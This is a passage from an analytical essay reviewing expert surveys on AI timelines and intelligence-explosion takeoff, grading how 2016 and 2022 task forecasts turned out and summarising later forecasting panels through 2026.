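| 2017 | 548 readers of a news site | Same | 2039 | 22 | — |
| 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | Do 90% of paid tasks with one system | 2051 | 32.5 | — |
| 2018 | Same | Do 99% of paid tasks with one system | 2068 | 50 | — |
| 2018 | Attendees at HLAI | Human-level AI | 65% said within about 20 years | — | — |
| 2018 | 18 famous researchers | Human-level AI | 2093 | 75 | — |
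| 2019 | 289 machine-learning authors | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 | — |
| 2019 | 49 people who had also answered in 2016 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2076 | 57 | — |

Very few of the surveys in the table differ from one another in only one respect. Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's definition but changed the sample. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same conferences again but used a new definition, and only their repeat respondents answered the same question twice. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had considered the survey of the most cited researchers the least flawed of the early ones and thought it worth repeating regularly, but none of the later surveys in the table repeated it.

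### Had opinion about takeoff changed?

The only available comparison is between the most cited researchers surveyed in 2013 and the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2016. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, which suggests that mainstream opinion had barely changed.

However, the two questions required different amounts of improvement. The 2016 version of HLMI already beat people at every task, so it needed less further improvement than the 2013 version. But the 2016 question also set a higher endpoint, which increased the improvement needed, because machines had to become vastly better (or vastly cheaper) in all professions instead of greatly better in most. Nobody has measured the effect of either change.

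The 2013 figure also comes from only 29 people. If they were a random sample of the most cited researchers, the median for the whole group could easily lie anywhere between their tenth-lowest and twentieth-lowest answers. A moderate change of opinion in either direction would not have shown up, but the medians are evidence against a large one, such as mainstream researchers adopting the AGI group's 90%.

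### Why the dates for HLMI became later

The 50% date rose by 21 years between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the one in 2016, from 2040 to 2061. Stricter definitions, different samples and a real change of mind could each explain this. A rough calculation shows how much is left to explain once the simplest differences are removed:

- Ten years disappear if the starting point is the most cited researchers' date of 2050 instead of the date for all four groups, which AGI enthusiasts had pulled forward.
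- Five years come from the method, because the 2016 median was 2056 in the fixed-probabilities framing, the only one that Müller and Bostrom used.
- Three years are the time that passed between the surveys.
- The last three years are a longer wait, 40 years instead of 37.

The definition, the remaining differences between the samples and any change in opinion together account for only those last three years, though the individual effects could be large if they offset one another. For example, the stricter definition might have added fifteen years while the success of deep learning subtracted twelve.

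Walsh's survey is evidence that the definition did not have a large effect. He used the fixed-probabilities framing and the easier definition, which should have produced earlier dates, but his experts put HLMI 44 and 48 years away, further than the 40 years in 2016. Grace and colleagues described Walsh's question as "almost identical" to theirs and took the similar dates as support for their own results, even though his definition was easier.

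Gruetzemacher's respondents gave forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks that differed by as much as 25 years when they saw both on successive pages. People who see only one definition may pay less attention to how strict it is and answer about human-level AI in general. Wording can still matter a great deal when it changes what people imagine, as it did in 2016, when respondents gave much later dates for full automation.

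There is stronger evidence that the answers depend on who is surveyed. People at the three conferences in 2018 filled in the same form within a few weeks of each other, and those at the meeting on human-level AI gave much earlier dates. Differences in who was surveyed are therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the rise since 2013.

The 49 repeat respondents give the best evidence on whether people changed their minds, because they answered under the same definition and framing both times. Their forecast date was 14 years later the second time, so they show no sign of growing optimism that a stricter definition might have hidden. But the change is not statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues analysed the two framings separately, they found a difference among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03) and none among those who named years (p = 0.86). Even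 if nobody had changed their mind, two tests would have about a 6% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower.

The repeat respondents' answers cover only 2016 to 2019, but most of the shift to later published dates had happened by 2016. No survey questioned the same people in both 2013 and 2016, so experts may have changed their minds between those years.

Researchers became more optimistic about particular tasks. In 2019 the new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered. The 50% date for an AI writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The dates were earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, asking when each milestone would be achieved and made public, not just when it would be feasible. Yet the date for HLMI hardly changed, and respondents' dates for the milestones had no significant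 correlation with their dates for HLMI. Many apparently did not treat faster progress on specific tasks as a reason to expect HLMI sooner.

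## How the 2016 forecasts of specific tasks turned out

Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each person saw four of the tasks, chosen at random. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median date for a 50% chance of success was 2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 tasks, so most of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened. None of them is about takeoff, but they test how well the experts could predict the speed and direction of AI progress.

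### What "feasible" means

Respondents had to say when each task would be feasible. According to AI Impacts, the form counted a task as feasible once a laboratory with top resources could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to try. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess which projects companies would find worthwhile. But the definition makes a forecast hard to grade when no system has done the task, because the task may be too hard, or perhaps no large laboratory has tried it.

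The task descriptions are also open to interpretation. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, but the task was to beat professional testers at "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker, but the task was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, whose main event usually seats about nine at a table. The two people who graded the whole list in 2023 both counted poker as done and Atari as not done, though they could reasonably have decided the opposite in each case.

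### Levermore's score

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, allowed a year for a laboratory to carry out a task once it was feasible. He therefore expected any task that became feasible within 5.5 years of the survey to have been done publicly within 6.5 years, by February 2023. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought the number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He estimated from the experts' median forecasts that they had expected about nine.

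He also calculated the experts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They scored 0.21. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

His table contains enough to repeat the calculation. He rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. For example, the median respondent gave the school history essay a 10% chance within 2 years and a 50% chance within 7, so after 5.5 years it counted as 10%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. The 32 tasks then fall into three groups:

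- On 19 tasks the forecast was off by 0.1. Eighteen had a 10% forecast and didn't happen, and poker had a 90% forecast and did. Each adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.19.
- Seven tasks had a 50% forecast. Each adds 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happened, for a total of 1.75.
- Six tasks had a 10% forecast and happened anyway. Each adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 4.86.

The sum is 6.80, and dividing it by 32 gives about 0.21. Another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gives 0.19, but the table supports 0.21.

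Levermore then tested whether later or earlier dates would have scored better. Making every date 1.2 times further away worsened the score to 0.25, and making every date 1.2 times closer worsened it to 0.24. Shifts by a factor of 1.5 gave 0.27 and 0.29. He concluded that the experts' general sense of the pace of progress had been about right.

The differences are probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many tasks had a 10% date exactly five years away, and multiplying that by 1.2 moves it past the 5.5-year cut-off. Dropping these forecasts to 0% reproduces Levermore's 0.25. Keeping them at 10%, as his rule for the original score implies, gives 0.23 for both of the smaller shifts and 0.24 and 0.25 for the larger ones. The experts' own dates still do best, but by a small margin.

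The score is also less impressive when compared with a very simple forecast. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The experts were good at estimating how many tasks AI would master, but their knowledge of particular tasks added only a little. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but that was a single, rather unlucky shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

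### Alexander's comparison with 2022

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded the same list a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He agreed with Levermore on every task except the school essay, which he counted as done. By his count, AI had mastered six tasks before the median date and six later or not yet, so the experts showed no bias in either direction. Only Angry Birds, a computer game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, had passed its 90% date without AI mastering it. Alexander called the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling".

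Alexander changed his mind when he looked at the next round. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts put almost identical questions to authors from the same two conferences in the summer of 2022 and received 738 replies, mostly from new respondents. Their median date for AI winning at poker was 2027, but Alexander considered that done in 2019. Their median date was 2025 for both writing simple Python programs and sorting unfamiliar images into classes, which he considered done in 2021.

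Respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI had already mastered, and so interpreted the task as something harder. Alexander could check this because OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that ChatGPT could do five more of the tasks. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, much like the other tasks on the list. Across all the tasks, the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to succeed correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

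Some respondents may have had higher standards than Alexander's judges, for instance about what counts as a good answer to an open question. Others may not have known the latest results, since a computer vision specialist who was asked about poker had no particular reason to have heard of Pluribus. Neither explanation makes the forecasts more useful. Experts who don't know what AI can already do outside their own area will struggle to predict when it will do more.

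### A comfortable distance from the present

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. That is half the six-year shift that would have occurred if respondents had always named the same number of years from the present. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks and likewise found that 15 had later dates than in 2016 and three had earlier ones.

Alexander suspects that many respondents, rather than calculating a date, chose a number of years that both sounded right for a hard but not impossible problem and expressed support for the people working on it. He compares this to Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Such a habit produces accurate forecasts if progress happens to match it. In 2016 people put tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years away, and AI did manage several of them around then. By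 2022 such tasks were months away or already done, and the same habit produced bad forecasts.

The medians support his suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten. Tasks as different as composing a hit song, assembling LEGO and transcribing speech in a noisy room are unlikely to have all been the same number of years away.

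The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck, but respondents weren't just repeating a number out of habit. Their estimates for eight tasks fell from exactly ten years in 2016 to exactly five in 2022, so they did bring those tasks closer as time passed, if only to the next round number. They also moved the date for matching the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. These were the two largest changes on the list, and both were in the right direction.

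### Mathematics came decades early

The Putnam is a six-hour competition for university students in North America, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. In 2016 the median respondent who named years gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants within 35 years. Those who named probabilities gave it a 5% chance within ten years.

The Putnam task took nine and a half years. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, reports that a system built by the company Axiom Math solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition in December 2025 and the other four over the following days. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The best student scored 110 points, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, so the system would have lost to the best students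 within the six hours, but it beat them all with a few more days. The definition of "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year of further work, so the task was clearly feasible by then, about 25 years before the median date.

The theorem task had the latest forecast date of all the tasks. AI had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and come up with the theorems itself. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This work was routine and largely autonomous, but people chose the problems, so the manuscripts don't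 show that the model can decide which theorems are worth proving. AI met the task's other conditions about 40 years before the median forecast date.

Respondents were still too cautious in 2023, when Grace and colleagues added the harder task of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks on the new form. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so the proof doesn't meet the condition about human help, though it would still have surprised most of the forecasters.

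### Robots and games

The experts did much better at forecasting when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. Their median date was 2026. In April 2026, a humanoid robot steering itself won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). The human record is 57:20. The robot averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 kilometres, faster than any human has ever run that distance.

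Someone forecasting a year earlier might well have chosen a much later date. Only six of the 21 robots finished the 2025 race, as Mukherjee (2026) recalls in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. The 2022 respondents had moved the date back to 2032.

Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that people who build robots regard sprinting as the easy part of the problem. Two other tasks on the list depend on handling objects. The median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about the end of 2021, and to assemble any LEGO set by 2026. Alexander listed both as not yet done in June 2023. Robotics companies have since shown machines folding clothes, but a demonstration doesn't establish that a robot can keep up with a shop employee. The LEGO task requires general-purpose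 hardware, and assembling a single set wouldn't be enough.

Respondents who named probabilities gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players at new Angry Birds levels within ten years, the highest figure for any task. AI still hadn't done so in June 2023. This result is hard to interpret because "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to. A laboratory might well have succeeded at Angry Birds, but it had little to gain from trying. Laundry is better evidence that respondents underestimated a problem, since a robot that could fold clothes as fast as a person would be worth a great deal of money.

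### The count in December 2026

The table lists the median dates from both surveys. Alexander's grades cover the years up to 2023. The last two rows and the 5 km race are based on the later results.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
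| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | 2025 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
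| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Translate like a bilingual amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled image | 2024 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
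| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Not by June 2023 |
| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match a novice at any new computer game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
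| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | April 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by June 2023 |
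| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2051 | 2027 | December 2025 |
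| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, except for choosing the theorems |

That makes 14 tasks, or 13 if AI must choose its own theorems. The true number is probably higher, because AI has improved greatly since June 2023 at several of the other tasks, such as translating and reading aloud.

Levermore left out the answers of people who named probabilities, because the earliest date they were asked about was ten years away, in 2026. Adding up their median probabilities for that date gives about 13 feasible tasks. Doing the same for the people who named years, with rough interpolation between their dates, gives about 18. AI has already reached the first total, and it has passed the second if it has since mastered at least five of the 18 tasks that the table lists as not done by June 2023. On this rough test, the people who named probabilities were too cautious about the overall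 pace, and those who named years were closer.

### What the errors imply for automated research

Levermore noticed in 2023 that, relative to the forecasts, AI had advanced faster in writing and programming and more slowly in games and robotics. The mathematics results make this contrast much stronger. Only four tasks had median dates after 2026, and all four were very difficult intellectual work for people: deciphering a language, writing a bestseller, excelling at the Putnam and proving new theorems. AI has now done the last two, 25 and 40 years early respectively. The tasks already overdue in 2023 included laundry and several computer games, which most people can learn in an afternoon.

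Respondents seem to have judged difficulty partly by how hard a task is for people. If so, they probably made the same mistake about the job of AI researcher. In 2016 the median forecast put its automation 50 years away, the same as for proving publishable theorems. Most AI research is reading, reasoning and writing code, so it has more in common with the tasks AI managed earlier than forecast than with folding shirts.

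But there are two reasons not to make the date for AI research 40 years earlier too. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works. In AI research, no program can determine whether an experiment is worth running, and running it may take weeks of computing time. The forecast was also for an occupation, which includes choosing the problems, and that is the one part of the theorem task AI has not clearly managed.

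The 2023 survey included tasks closer to actual AI research, and the old pattern appeared again, with respondents expecting AI to wire a house before it could write papers like their own. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of AI replicating a published study in 12 years, of it installing the wiring in a new house in 17 years, and of it carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a publishable paper in 19 years.

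Experts can forecast better over short periods with precise targets. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a later survey of people interested in AI, the median one-year forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Those forecasters could start from the latest scores and extend a recent trend. The 2016 respondents had no comparable scores for AI systems doing research, the task that matters most to an intelligence explosion, so they had to rely mostly on how hard the task seemed.

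## 2022–2026: the self-improvement question asked again and measured

In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked new samples of AI researchers the 2016 questions about an intelligence explosion. Between the two surveys, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, but the answers about what would follow HLMI hardly changed. Later panels asked forecasters about more specific signs of faster AI research. By autumn 2026, AI companies were also publishing figures on how much of their research AI was doing.

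### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 researchers who had published at the two machine-learning conferences it had used in 2016, and 17% replied. For the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues added four more leading AI venues, and 15% of the people they reached replied. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they first wrote to two random groups of about 1,000 people and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50.

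HLMI still meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the three questions about an explosion kept their 2016 wording. The results were:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date for full automation of labour | 2136–38 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Explosion argument at least an even bet | 50–51% | 54% | 53% |
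| Explosion argument likely or quite likely | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Median chance of a tenfold technological speed-up within 2 / 30 years of HLMI | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 2 / 30 years of HLMI | 10% / 50% | 10% / 60% | 10% / 60% |

The share of respondents who thought the explosion argument likely was the same in 2023 as in 2016, and it fell slightly in the year when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. In 2023, 299 people answered this question, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the small differences between years could easily be chance. The only median that changed was the probability of superintelligence within 30 years, which had already risen by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

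The change in the HLMI date is much harder to dismiss. Among respondents who named years, the difference between the two rounds was statistically significant (p = 0.0001). Researchers from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the full sample. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years forecast later dates than the half who named years. Even so, they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for both halves combined in 2022.

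The exact year is less certain, because fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both involve judgement calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). But Grace and colleagues used the same method in both years, so the method is unlikely to explain the drop.

ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and Grace and colleagues also mention governments' first moves towards regulation and two well-publicised letters about AI safety. The letters may have made early dates more acceptable to give without providing researchers with any new evidence about the technology. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those forecasts moved later, though dates that are already close have less room to move earlier.

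Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to replace AI researchers sooner than those in 2016 had, though they gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. The 2023 respondents also gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, which would be a small step towards recursive self-improvement.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal version of the 2023 paper, published that October, did not include them. The following April, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still used the date of 2047 from the 2023 survey.

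### Why the explosion answers barely moved

Respondents had to assume that HLMI exists when they answered the questions about speed-up and superintelligence. Someone who used a chatbot and then expected HLMI in 2047 instead of 2060 could therefore move their date for superintelligence without changing their view of the two years after HLMI. For example, someone who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and superintelligence a 60% chance within 30 years of HLMI, had to give superintelligence at least a 30% chance by 2090. If they moved the HLMI date to 2047, they had to give it at least a 30% chance by 2077. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected superintelligence sooner, but did not think it any more likely to follow quickly after HLMI.

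The progress of 2023 gave mixed evidence about takeoff. Much of it came from training larger models on more chips, which suggests that artificial researchers might soon run short of hardware. But the new models could also write useful code, and writing code is a large part of an AI researcher's job. A forecaster who noticed both facts might reasonably have kept their old answer.

Medians can also hide small changes of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 60% of respondents answer "10% or less" in one survey and 51% do so in the next, the median can be exactly 10% both times.

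Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so few had an established opinion to revise on either question. Yet the HLMI answers changed a great deal. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT gave researchers something concrete to base a date on, while nobody in 2023 had comparable news about how fast AI could improve AI.

The respondents were also different people each time. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote again to those who had answered in 2016 or 2019, to compare the same researchers' answers over time, but its summary of that round does not report their results.

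### A pilot survey on threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR, which tests what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029.

METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

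The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then forecast again, assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to manage such projects. If not, they must have thought that it could do so without tripling the pace of progress, which would be a serious objection to the argument for an intelligence explosion.

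The deadline is another reason a forecaster who firmly expected an explosion could give a low probability. The last two-year period that counts is 2027–2028. If AI reached this level only at the end of 2027, after a year of progress at the 2018–2024 pace, the other five years' worth of progress would have to fit into 2028.

The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

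The groups disagreed most about effects outside AI. The survey covered four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when everyone assumed that AI progress would accelerate tenfold. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extremes, so they could accept very fast AI progress without expecting the rest of the world to speed up with it.

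With so few participants, a single changed answer could noticeably move either median. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR calls the results merely suggestive. The survey's definition is likely to remain useful longer than its medians, because later researchers can check whether effective compute grew that fast.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives the planned length as three years. The more than 330 experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Because the same people keep answering, LEAP can show whether individuals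 change their minds, unlike surveys that use a new sample each time.

The institute designed its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, to examine the idea that AI could cause an explosion of capabilities by improving AI. However, the forecasts in its summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, are about indirect signs:

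- The median expert expected the best AI score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.
- The share of new employees at large technology companies with a year's experience or less would stay near 7% until 2040.
- The value of leading AI companies per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.
- The capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

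Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the first forecast. A commenter on the summary noted that the test set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them where earlier models had solved three between them. The miss is therefore less striking than it looks, but it is in the same direction as the experts' errors about programming and mathematics in 2016.

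None of these signs would clearly reveal a feedback loop. Companies could stop hiring beginners because AI does routine work, even if research did not speed up. Data centres are more relevant, since a shortage of computing power could slow a takeoff, but investors might fund them because they expect many paying customers.

### The June 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May of that year. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

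The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it did happen by then, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The date comparable to those in the earlier surveys is therefore about 2057.

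This is ten years later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey, although HLMI also includes physical work. LEAP's panel has many economists and policy specialists, who may be more cautious than AI researchers. Panelists also had to forecast when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

LEAP is useful because it can track how individual panelists' answers change. In summer 2025 and again in the 2026 wave, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a small change given how quickly AI progressed in those nine months. In the 2026 wave, the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance.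 Those levels would presumably include an intelligence explosion, but they might also include a slower transformation on the scale of agriculture.

The panel also forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase expected by the end of the year.

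### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by various dates. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030. About fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

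Even so, the 2027 forecast will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts it. The Clay Institute requires at least two years to pass after publication in a suitable outlet, so the proof can't count before late 2028. Acceptance took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier problem to earn a prize.

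Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, had noticed this rule and put the chance at 2% for 2027 but as high as 40% for 2030. The median expert's 10% for 2027 is hard to explain unless many experts overlooked the rule. For those who knew it, the 2030 question was whether a solution would appear by 2028. Their answers combine a forecast about AI with one about a prize committee, so the result will be a poor measure of how well they understood AI.

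Their written reasons are more useful. Many who gave low probabilities thought these problems needed deep new concepts or a new kind of AI. One specialist wrote that existing AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". If AI could only recombine known methods, there would also be reason to doubt that it could take over AI research. The proof weakens this objection, though some of the ideas may have been Alpöge's.

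Forecasters who gave high probabilities often relied on a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem. They were right to expect fast progress, but it was a different company's AI that helped to solve a different problem.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

One of LEAP's first questions came closer to asking how fast AI would advance in general. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress through 2030. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the form had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match.

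The blogger titotal showed that the report had confused three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

A panelist's own probability of rapid progress can differ widely from her forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid", as an example adapted from titotal's shows. Suppose she puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she held the same view of her colleagues but answered 23% to the question on the form, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

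Nobody knows how many people worked this out. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and many others probably misread it too, since the institute's own staff had mixed up the versions. The 23% may therefore be close to what the average expert believed about rapid progress, but only because people answered the wrong question.

The institute corrected its report but defended the format. It argued that a count of panelists' votes in 2030 will produce a definite result, so researchers can score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". This is an advantage, but titotal's solution keeps it by asking each person for their own probability as well as a forecast of the panel's vote.

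Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the "slow" scenario, in which household robots could already make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Bouchard considered this extremely unlikely. If the slowest option describes impressive progress, respondents may take that as normal and give higher probabilities to the faster options. Adding a question about people's own beliefs would not fix that.

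### How much of the research AI does

Most figures companies published in autumn 2026 show how much AI research is done by AI, which is only the first step in the feedback loop.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

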